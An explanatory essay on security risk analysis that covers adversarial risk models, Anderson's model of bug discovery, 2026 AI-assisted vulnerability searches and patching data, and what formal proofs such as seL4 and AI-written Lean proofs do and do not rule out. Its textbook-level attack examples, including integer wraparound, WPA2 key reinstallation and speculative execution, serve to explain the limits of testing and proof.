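Ezell responded that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. They also warned against trusting a model because it did well on past data. A model that only projects current conflicts forward can score well on accuracy while missing every new outbreak.

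Records of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so A looks like the priority. But elite teams carried out most of the A attacks, and ordinary teams carried out nearly all of the B attacks. Separating them reverses the picture:

| Team | Success rate for A | Success rate for B |
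|---|---|---|
| Elite | 50% | 91% |
| Ordinary | 5% | 10% |

If stronger defences against A push both kinds of team towards B, each kind will succeed about twice as often as before. The defender's records were accurate, but they reflected how the attackers had assigned their teams, which the attackers could change.

The main critics in this dispute were not independent of one another. Parnell chaired the National Research Council's 2008 committee, and Brown and Cox sat on it, according to its membership list. DHS was defending its own work. The arithmetic in the examples is correct regardless, but the examples are invented and do not show how often real assessments go wrong in this way.

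### Defender-attacker-defender models

*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) instead includes the attacker's decision in its model. The defender invests in protection, the attacker chooses an attack, and the defender then responds. The model still assigns probabilities to events that neither side controls, such as whether anyone detects the attack in time. Analysts compare defences by the damage that the attacker's best reply to each one would do.

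Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, work through a small case, with damage in arbitrary units. Without any investment, each of three possible attacks does 10 units of damage. A budget of 3 buys a defence that reduces the damage to 6 for attack 1, 8 for attack 2 and 7 for attack 3. It also pays for two emergency responses:

- The broad response reduces the damage from attack 2 or attack 3 by one unit.
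- The narrow response reduces the damage from attack 2 by two units and does nothing against the others.

The defender cannot tell exactly which attack is under way but can split effort between the responses. Putting all of it into the narrow response would reduce attack 2 to 6 units but leave attack 3 at 7. Splitting it equally reduces both to 6.5, the best the defender can do with this budget.

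The attacker's best plan is then to choose attack 2 or attack 3 with equal probability. The calculation produces these probabilities, as the committee wanted, and they change when the defence does. The 6.5 is also an upper limit. In *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of its report, the committee notes that the defender does better than the model predicts if the terrorists aim for something other than maximum damage. An event tree with the wrong attack probabilities gives no such limit. However, the limit covers only the attacks that analysts included, and it is only as accurate as their damage estimates.

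DHS's complaint about overestimating terrorists still matters, because a defender who plans for a perfect attacker may spend money defending against attacks that nobody would attempt. As a compromise, Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* derives the probability of each attack from a model of the attacker, but allows the defender to be unsure what the attacker wants and believes.

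In one example, the defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights, which would reduce a hijacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.1. The defender thinks there are two kinds of attacker, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and gives a range of possible aims and beliefs for each. The calculation finds the attacker's best choice for each combination of aims and beliefs. The probability of a hijacking is the total probability of the combinations for which hijacking is the best choice.

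An attacker's beliefs include a guess about what the defender will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop this chain when the defender has no more information. They then use a distribution that assumes as little as possible and check whether the answer is sensitive to it. This method uses everything the defender knows about the attacker, but unlike the worst-case calculation, it gives no upper limit if the defender's ranges are wrong.

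Wyss, of Sandia National Laboratories, is more sceptical of modelling attackers' choices. He thinks game theory is poorly suited to problems with many adversaries and many targets, especially when attacks are rare and their consequences extreme.

### Which probabilities still work

A failure probability remains usable when the attacker can neither influence nor observe the chance event behind it. Suppose each security camera at a plant is out of order 1% of the time. An intruder who cannot tell which cameras are working has a 1% chance of passing a broken one, but an intruder who can tell will wait until the camera they need to pass fails. Brown and Cox make a similar point about an attacker who strikes only on days when the chance of success is high enough. The success rate then depends on the attacker's patience, which analysts cannot estimate from data about the equipment. Random faults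 therefore still belong in the calculation, but analysts must also ask who can see or cause them.

Probabilities can also describe what happens after a given attack, such as how far a released pathogen spreads or how many people receive treatment in time. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley say that probabilistic risk analysis still has an important role in assessing attackers' capabilities, targets' vulnerabilities and the consequences of attacks. A lack of data often limits estimates of those consequences. The National Research Council committee found that DHS's disease models were more detailed than the evidence on any of the listed pathogens could support.

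Analysts can also rank defences under stated assumptions about the attacker. In the port example, splitting the budget is best if the attacker can investigate B, and protecting B is best if the attacker can investigate neither port. Neither conclusion requires an estimate of how often attacks occur.

The estimated frequency of attack can't be treated as constant over the years that matter for designing a plant. It can change overnight because a new group forms, a weapon becomes cheaper, or another site improves its security and makes this one the easier target. An analyst who enters 10⁻⁵ attacks per year at the start of an event tree, where the frequency of broken pipes would normally go, is assuming that none of this will change. Wyss accepts such estimates for short-term decisions, when current intelligence can show which targets need extra protection quickly, but prefers to rank attacks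 by their consequences and by how difficult they are to carry out, because difficulty changes more slowly and predictably than likelihood.

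## How do the available attacks grow with the attacker's capability?

Ranking attacks by difficulty, as Wyss prefers, works only while the difficulty stays roughly the same. Better tools lower it, either by finding more of the flaws a system already contains or by helping someone discover a class of attack that the analysis did not cover. Analysts can model the search for existing flaws with the mathematics of software testing. A new class of attack is harder to model because past testing may provide no evidence about it.

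### Why long testing brings slow gains

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), modelled how security improves as testers find and fix bugs. Suppose a program starts with N₀ bugs, and testers come across a given bug at a rate of r times per hour. That bug survives t hours of testing with probability e⁻ʳᵗ. If testers fix each bug as soon as they find it, the program's failure rate after t hours is

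E = Σ r e⁻ʳᵗ,

added up over all the original bugs. This rate can only fall. If it is E after t hours, it was at least E all along, so testers should already have found at least E × t bugs. They cannot have found more than N₀, so E is at most N₀/t.

Anderson argues that the failure rate of a large program follows a curve of the same shape over a wide range of t:

E ≈ K/t,

where K depends on how good the code was at the start. Bugs that turn up much more often than once in t hours have already gone, and much rarer ones add little to the rate. Most failures therefore come from bugs that take around t hours to find. If the program has equally many bugs in every tenfold range of rarity, the number with rates between r and r + dr is (K/r)dr, and the sum becomes

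E = ∫ r × (K/r) × e⁻ʳᵗ dr = K/t.

Under this rule, making failures ten times rarer takes ten times as much testing in total. Program A1 in Butler and Finelli's data roughly followed this pattern, with each bug taking about four times as long to find as the one before. Security flaws may run out even more slowly. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* cites Rescorla, who studied vulnerability databases and found that discovery depletes the supply of flaws very slowly, and could not rule out that the rate of discovery is constant.

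### Openness and better tools

Anderson used the model to ask whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose every bug takes λ times as long to find without the source. Keeping the code closed then makes an attacker λ times slower. But if the defenders also tested without the source, their t hours were worth only t/λ, and they left more bugs behind. The two effects cancel:

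(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t.

Openness therefore helps attack and defence equally in Anderson's ideal world, where bugs are numerous and independent, people find them at random, and developers fix them immediately.

The same calculation applies to a better search tool if both sides have had it from the start. But AI tools arrived after developers had tested and released most of today's software. Suppose defenders have tested a program for t hours when both sides acquire a tool that searches 100 times faster. Until the defenders use it, an attacker finds flaws at a rate of 100K/t instead of K/t. To bring the rate back down to K/t, the defenders need a total equivalent to 100t hours of testing at the old speed, including the t hours they have already done. The rest takes 0.99t hours with the new tool, almost as long as all their earlier testing, or less if they run many copies at once.

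### A million rare bugs

In Anderson's extreme case, which is worse for the defender, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who works for a million hours will fix about 1,000 bugs, but there is only about a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. The failure rate hardly falls at first because all the bugs are equally hard to find.

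As an illustration, the table extends this example to an attacker who searches 100 times faster. An effective hour is the amount of searching either side could do in an hour before the speedup.

| Defender's effective hours | Bugs removed | Attacker's wait at the original speed | Attacker's wait at 100 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1,000 hours | 10 hours |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,001 hours | 10 hours |
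| 100 million | 9.5% | 1,105 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 billion | 63% | 2,718 hours | 27 hours |
| 4.6 billion | 99% | 100,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

If both sides search 100 times faster, the defender's million hours become 100 million effective hours. This removes less than 10% of the bugs, and the attacker needs 11 hours to find one of the rest. To raise the attacker's time back to 1,000 hours, the defender must remove 99% of the bugs, which takes 46 million hours even at the higher speed. With 10,000 machines, the defender could do this in a little over six months, but an attacker with as many machines would then need about six minutes.

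The number of attackers can also change suddenly. In a later paper, Anderson recalls that in the early 1990s Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*. Students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, put a lot of effort into breaking the encryption.

### What AI searches found in 2026

Mozilla has published some of the most useful evidence, because its own engineers fixed the Firefox bugs it counts. A search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model.

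Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how many copies of the model searched in parallel, each in one file, and checked suspected bugs by writing and running test cases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April 2026 it fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. One of the bugs found with AI was 20 years old, and another had gone undetected through years of fuzzing, which is automated testing with malformed inputs.

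The rise from 22 to 271 suggests that the first search missed most of the findable bugs. The better model may not account for the whole rise, because Mozilla was also improving the software that directs the search. A bug is usually only part of an attack, because an attacker would need to combine several to get through Firefox's layers of protection. Mozilla also generally does not check whether a bug can be exploited in practice.

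Anthropic's own programme is much larger, but outsiders have confirmed less of it. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within weeks the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and hired six security firms to check some of the results. The table compares the May totals given by The Decoder (2026) with those Anthropic (2026) published in November.

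| Open-source findings, all severities | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (91%) | 6,009 (94%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The 5,087 November reports went to 680 projects. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be false.

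The 94% means that reviewers agreed a flaw was real, not necessarily that attackers could use it. It includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix (Anthropic, 2026). The model's severity ratings are less reliable. Of 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical by May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as that severe. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares findings that both the model and the maintainers rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

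Individual projects can fare much worse than the average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The article also describes a new count by Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, who found only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, about a third of the 629 on its dashboard.

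The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* to Anthropic's first figures because the company withheld the details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and releases the details once the deadline for a fix passes. Outsiders can then check the details against the fingerprint.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that its automated system, NOVA, analysed 3,915 open-source projects in two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities (Zou, 2026, *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*). NOVA uses several AI models to read the code and confirms a flaw only after reproducing it in a clean environment. About 40% of the findings rate as high or critical under the newest version of the standard scoring system, but only 29% under the previous version.

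Outsiders cannot check the total because Unit 42 named no projects, published no identifiers and did not say when it had reported the flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*. Palo Alto Networks sells a service that blocks attacks on unpatched software, which gives it a commercial interest in reporting a large total. The findings are concentrated in a few projects. The 82 projects outside the Go and JavaScript/TypeScript groups produced 57% of them, or about 97 each, while the other 3,833 averaged fewer than two.

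The overlap between searches matters more than the total number of bugs found for predicting what attackers will find next. If independent searches keep finding the same bugs, few are probably left. Unit 42 compared several models on the same 14 projects. The most productive model found 235 vulnerabilities, including 185 that no other model found. The least productive found 139, including 93 that no other model found. This may mean that many flaws remain, or that each model is good at finding different kinds. Either way, a defender who has searched with one model should expect an attacker using another to find additional flaws.

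### From finding to fixing

Anderson's model assumes that developers fix a bug as soon as they find it, which fits 2026 badly. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some of the rest were recent, and others may have been false alarms, but Anthropic acknowledged in May that several maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. It put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks. That probably understates the delay, because the average leaves out unpatched bugs, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported by then.

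Checking suspected flaws can be cheap. Times Leader's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that a Microsoft tool took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in the Linux kernel. More careful filtering also seems to help maintainers. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, Microsoft and GitHub found 9,791 potential problems in six open-source projects. After removing duplicates and having specialists review the rest, they sent maintainers only 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. Developers had fixed 55 of the reported problems by November 15.

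A patch protects only the people who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covers about 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations had completely fixed 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, says the underlying data include more than a billion patching records. The data predate the surge in vulnerabilities discovered by AI, so AI did not cause the slowdown.

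*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Recent outages at organisations including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the FAA suggest that hurried patches are breaking systems. Organisations that test patches more carefully stay exposed for longer, and publishing a fix gives attackers a clue to the flaw. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can act on such clues quickly enough to weaken embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

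### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Mozilla expects that defenders will eventually be able to find every bug, because the number of bugs is finite. Until now, an attacker could spend months of expert work on finding a single bug, while defenders had to protect the whole program. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview can find every category of bug that human experts can. If so, finding bugs becomes easier for everyone, and attackers gain less of an advantage from a long search. Developers can also search first, even before they release the code.

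A finite number of bugs doesn't by itself help defenders much, since the system with a million rare bugs also has a finite number. Defenders gain only if they remove bugs faster than attackers' tools improve and faster than new code adds more. Mozilla acknowledges that it has not yet found all the bugs in Firefox. It also warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, so that bugs become more complex as fast as tools get better at finding them. Anderson's later paper describes a similar balance, in which each round of new code cancels out the reliability gained by fixing old bugs.

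So far, attacks have not increased as fast as discoveries of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) finds that attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of the year, about the same as in 2024 and 2025, although the number published had risen 45% in six months. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. VulnCheck concludes that the danger has been overhyped, but cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years later.

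Its figures also show that patching in 43 days can be too late, even though the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. About 39% of the flaws added to VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities in those six months were attacked within a month of publication, and over half of those were attacked on or before the day of publication. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now recommends patching the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

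Mozilla's argument is therefore strongest for software like Firefox, whose developer controls the code and had more than 100 people to help fix it. It is much weaker for a library maintained by a few volunteers, or for medical devices and industrial equipment, which Zou notes can be slow or risky to patch. Attackers may use AI to find flaws in these systems years before anyone fixes them.

### Attacks that nobody had listed

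For about 20 years, banks protected cash machine users' PINs with special cryptographic processors that few people outside the payment industry paid attention to. The first published attacks appeared in late 2000. The flaws were related, so one discovery led to others, and researchers soon found many more attacks. In a later paper, Anderson judged that these had made the technology largely ineffective.

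In the K/t model, the flaws that a new class of attack exploits have their own value of t, which is close to zero however long testers have spent looking for other kinds. Suppose testers have spent a million hours on known kinds of flaw and 100 hours on a new kind. If K is the same for both, an hour spent searching for the new kind is 10,000 times as likely to find something. A proof can fail in a similar way if the attack uses something that the proof's environment model left out.

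A familiar class can have the same effect when it suddenly becomes easy to search for. Only 8% of NOVA's findings were of kinds that fuzzing detects well, which mostly make a program crash or exhaust its resources. Many of the others were logic errors, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. Security engineers have long known about such errors, but they don't necessarily crash a program, so years of fuzzing provide little evidence that they are absent.

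Mozilla doubts that AI will discover entirely new forms of vulnerability. Its engineers have seen no AI-found bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and they point out that people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about it. This is reasonable evidence about browsers, which experts have studied closely for years, but it is less reassuring about systems that have had little outside scrutiny. Once people started looking for attacks on the bank processors, they found them without AI.

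Defenders can also deal with a whole class of attacks at once. Anderson's later paper notes that most vulnerabilities then reported in operating systems involved one kind of memory error, and that better compilers, code analysis and processors might eventually make it obsolete. More recently, after researchers had repeatedly used one technique to escape Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the system, Mozilla changed the browser's design to block the technique instead of fixing each bug separately. Its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches and saw many attempts to use the same technique, which the new design had stopped.

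## What does a formal proof rule out, and where do verified systems still fail?

Mozilla's redesign of Firefox blocked a single attack technique. A formal proof can rule out more, because it shows that a property P holds for every input that the environment model E allows.

In the notation used earlier, f(x) = 0 for every input x in the model. The shares q(x) then no longer matter, so attackers gain nothing by choosing their inputs. Retrying doesn't help either, because 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ = 0 for any n, and there is no failing input for a faster search tool to find. Attackers have to cause a harm that P does not rule out, do something that E leaves out, or exploit a fault in the hardware and tools of the trusted base.

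### A proof about a bounds check

Suppose a server stores a 1,000-byte record, and clients request part of it by sending a starting position s and a length n. Passwords or encryption keys may be stored next to the record in memory, so the server must never send bytes from outside the record. The programmer therefore makes the server reply only if s + n ≤ 1,000.

This check works for ordinary whole numbers, but a 32-bit processor starts again from zero when a sum reaches 2³², or 4,294,967,296. If an attacker sends s = 4,294,967,000 and n = 500, the processor calculates 204 and the request passes the check. The memory address wraps in the same way, so the reply begins with the 296 bytes stored just before the record.

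Ordinary clients never send such a request, so the server could run for years without a failure. A tester trying random 32-bit values of s and n would need about 4.3 million attempts on average to find a bad request that passes, but someone who reads the code and knows how processors add can find one in minutes.

A safe version first checks that n ≤ 1,000 and then that s ≤ 1,000 − n. Here P is "every byte in the reply comes from the record", and the proof takes three steps:

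1. Since n ≤ 1,000, the value of 1,000 − n lies between 0 and 1,000, so the subtraction cannot wrap around.
2. Since s ≤ 1,000 − n, the true sum s + n is at most 1,000.
3. The reply contains bytes s to s + n − 1, and the record occupies positions 0 to 999, so every byte in the reply comes from the record.

These steps cover all 2⁶⁴ combinations of s and n. Testing them one by one at a billion per second would take 585 years.

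An attempt to prove the original check correct would fail at the sum, and a verification tool could return the attacker's numbers as a counterexample. This happens only if E describes 32-bit arithmetic. If E used ordinary whole numbers, there would be a valid proof that the faulty check is correct.

### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel controls a computer's memory and keeps its programs apart, so an attacker who has taken over one program will often attack the kernel next to reach the others.

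The main seL4 theorem, proved in 2009, is that the kernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. The specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, such as passing a message or granting access to a block of memory, but not how the code should do it. The theorem covers every request, with any values, in any order, so a hostile program cannot find a sequence of requests that crashes the kernel or overflows one of its buffers. Later proofs show that, in a correctly configured system, a program cannot read or change data that it has no permission to access.

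The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of hand-written assembly all worked correctly. For some processors, later work checked the compiled code against the C code, so the proofs for those versions no longer assume that the compiler is correct. The proofs also leave out timing, so a program might still learn something about another by measuring how long its own operations take.

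Proving the kernel's 8,700 lines of C correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines written for the proof checker Isabelle, according to *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025). That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for each line of code. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. Cyberagentur (2026), Germany's agency for cybersecurity research, found that formal verification had never been widely used in industry and that it was still unclear how to scale it to complex systems.

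Attack tests of verified systems are rare, but one had encouraging results. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited expert hackers to break into a helicopter's flight control software that researchers had built using formal methods. The hackers tried repeatedly but never gained unauthorised control. One team's failure is weak evidence of what a better-equipped team could do, but Brookings notes that experienced hackers with this kind of direct access almost always find a way in.

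### What AI has changed

A proof checker rejects invalid steps no matter who wrote them, so a language model can make thousands of mistakes and keep trying. In 2026 several groups used language models this way to verify far more code than before.

The largest project is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software, and the proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026).

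The project reused the libraries' existing fuzz tests as specifications. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes a string of bytes to the library. The fuzzer supplies millions of strings and watches for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these entry points into theorems, each stating that the program will not crash on any string smaller than 64 MB. The number of such strings has more than 150 million digits. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) defines "no crash" as a normal exit, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code).

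RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs, fixed them and proved the corrected versions safe. One bug in an image decoder appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find it because they usually keep their inputs small so that they can try more of them. The size limit in the theorems matters too, because they would not cover a similar bug that needed 65 MB.

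The theorems apply to machine code for RISC-V processors, so they do not depend on the compiler. They cover only single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux. Most people run these libraries on other processors, often in multithreaded programs. The theorems do not apply to those versions, although many of the bugs that Claude fixed would have affected them too. The property is also modest, because a decompression library could satisfy it while returning the wrong data every time.

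Google DeepMind tried to prove a stronger property of a single system. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that a team of AI agents called AlphaProof Code had verified the core cryptographic protections of Signal, the messaging protocol that WhatsApp also uses. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), the work took four weeks and was the first time the implementation of such a widely used protocol had been verified by any method.

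Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the main steps:

1. Agents defined in Lean, a programming language with its own proof checker, how an Arm processor's instructions, registers and memory work, and how Linux runs a program.
2. Researchers and agents wrote specifications of what Signal's cryptography should achieve. The proofs about the protocol took 1.2 million lines.
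3. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to prove that the compiled program matches those specifications, instruction by instruction.
4. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of it for people to review.

Human experts also reviewed every specification. The properties include secrecy, authentication, and two that deal with stolen keys. In Signal's terms, "forward secrecy" protects past messages if someone compromises a device later, and "post-compromise security" protects future messages after a past compromise.

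The proof covers less than some headlines suggested. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified program is a harness, a small program that calls the library, and that it covers only one-to-one conversations. Libnanews' *Signal* adds that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components are correct, so it would not rule out a mathematical attack on a cipher. The proof also doesn't cover the rest of the app, so it would still hold if someone added code that copied messages from the screen.

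Comparing four weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the savings because many agents worked in parallel. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that Google did not disclose the cost and that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis. Even so, the work would have taken experts years.

Ho, Fournet and colleagues at Microsoft applied a similar approach to SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). The project produced 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust code, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust. The agents wrote the proofs on their own, but experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. Agents can also move old proofs to new tools. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents helped port CompCert,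 a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks.

| System | Verified code | Lines of proof | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | The kernel does only what its specification allows |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | The code does not crash and gives the specified results |
| Signal (2026) | One compiled harness | 6.5 million | Messages stay secret and authentic under stated assumptions |
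| 123 libraries (2026) | 239 compiled entry points | 180 million | The programs do not crash on inputs under 64 MB |

The longest proofs in the table establish the weakest property. Proof length depends mostly on the amount of code and the decision to work with machine code, where one line of C can become several instructions.

### Failures in specifications and interfaces

Few studies have looked systematically for bugs in verified software. The most useful is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, over more than eight months. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers and came with a proof that the copies meet a defined standard of consistency. The researchers read the code, ran tests that interfered with the network and the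 file system, and checked whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

They found 16 bugs but none in the verified protocols, although they looked specifically for protocol bugs. Mature systems without proofs have many.

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that a server carries out a repeated request only once |
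| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could report an incorrect program as verified |
| Interface code | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in two pieces |

The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the "shim layer", connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs relied on assumptions about this code that were false. For example, Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates using a method that can lose or duplicate packets. If a packet arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and could overwrite newer data.

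At least six of the 16 bugs depend on something an attacker could send, repeat or block, though some of the 16 would rarely matter without an attacker. In Verdi, a client could ask for a key whose name contained a line break followed by a second command. The interface code treated the text after the line break as a separate request, and later requests then returned the wrong values. The proof covered every request the verified code could receive, but it didn't cover the interface code that split the client's input into requests.

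The study covers only three prototypes, and nobody can tell how many bugs the researchers missed. It looked mainly at source code and specifications, so it may understate the problems in operating systems and hardware. But it found 16 bugs outside what the proofs covered and none within it, which would be hard to explain if the proofs had done little to prevent bugs.

### Failures in the environment model

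A proof can also fail in practice because E leaves out something the attacker can do. This happened to WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks in 2017. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity.

In 2017 other researchers found that an attacker within radio range could block the fourth message. The router would then send the third message again, and many devices would install the same key a second time. This reset a counter meant to keep the device from using the same stream of key bits for two packets.

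To encrypt a message m, the device combines it with a stream of key bits k, written m ⊕ k. The operation ⊕ gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match, so combining anything with itself gives only zeros. If the device uses k for two messages, an attacker who records both can calculate

(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The key bits cancel out. If the attacker can guess m₁, perhaps because it is a standard greeting, they can compute m₂ from the equation. The attacker never learns the key, so the proved property was still true. The model ended when both sides had the key and did not include installing it. Radio interference must sometimes have made devices reinstall keys by accident, but this did little harm when nobody was recording the packets.

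Speculative execution causes a similar problem in hardware. To save time, a processor often predicts the result of a check and continues before it has the answer. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the work it did in the meantime. In 2018 researchers disclosed that the discarded work leaves traces an attacker can measure.

The safe bounds check from earlier is vulnerable to this. An attacker sends many valid requests, until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, and then sends one that points outside the record. The processor briefly reads the secret byte there. If the code that follows uses this byte to choose which memory location to load next, the processor keeps a copy of that location in its cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker then times loads from different locations, and the fast one reveals the byte. The three-step proof is still correct, because the server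 never sends anything from outside the record, but the proof used a model of a processor without a cache or predictions.

Engineers can usually deal with such a case once they know about it. They changed Wi-Fi devices to prevent them from installing the same key twice, and programmers can add an instruction that makes the processor wait for a check's result. Later proofs can include key installation or speculative execution in E. But no proof can show that E includes everything an attacker might use, just as no reactor analysis can show that it includes every accident.

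Even well-studied protocols can have gaps of this kind. The Double Ratchet is the part of Signal's protocol that keeps changing the keys. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) were the first to formally analyze it with all of its features, including support for messages that arrive out of order. To read a delayed message, a phone has to keep that message's key while newer messages come in, and a model without delays leaves out these stored keys. The researchers proved that the protocol recovers from a compromise, but they also found three attacks.

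### Failures in the trusted base

In early 2026 ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program that compresses and extracts files, and proved parts of it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a program verified in Lean. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so that the program looked like ordinary code, then gave it to a Claude agent. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on similar software. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs in places the proofs did not cover.

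One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. If the size recorded in a file is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and reads far more data into that space. This is the same mistake as in the faulty bounds check, and an attacker could trigger it with a 156-byte file. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

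The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for reading ZIP archive headers. That code had no proofs, and it tried to reserve as much memory as the header specified without checking the size, so a tiny file could crash the program.

The theorem about compression and decompression explains only part of the lack of memory errors. It covers files that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would write a file by hand. The project also has other proofs about how it decodes files, and the Lean language prevents many memory errors. Still, the pattern matches evidence from 2011, when researchers who tested C compilers found no bugs in the verified stages of CompCert but did find some in an unverified part.

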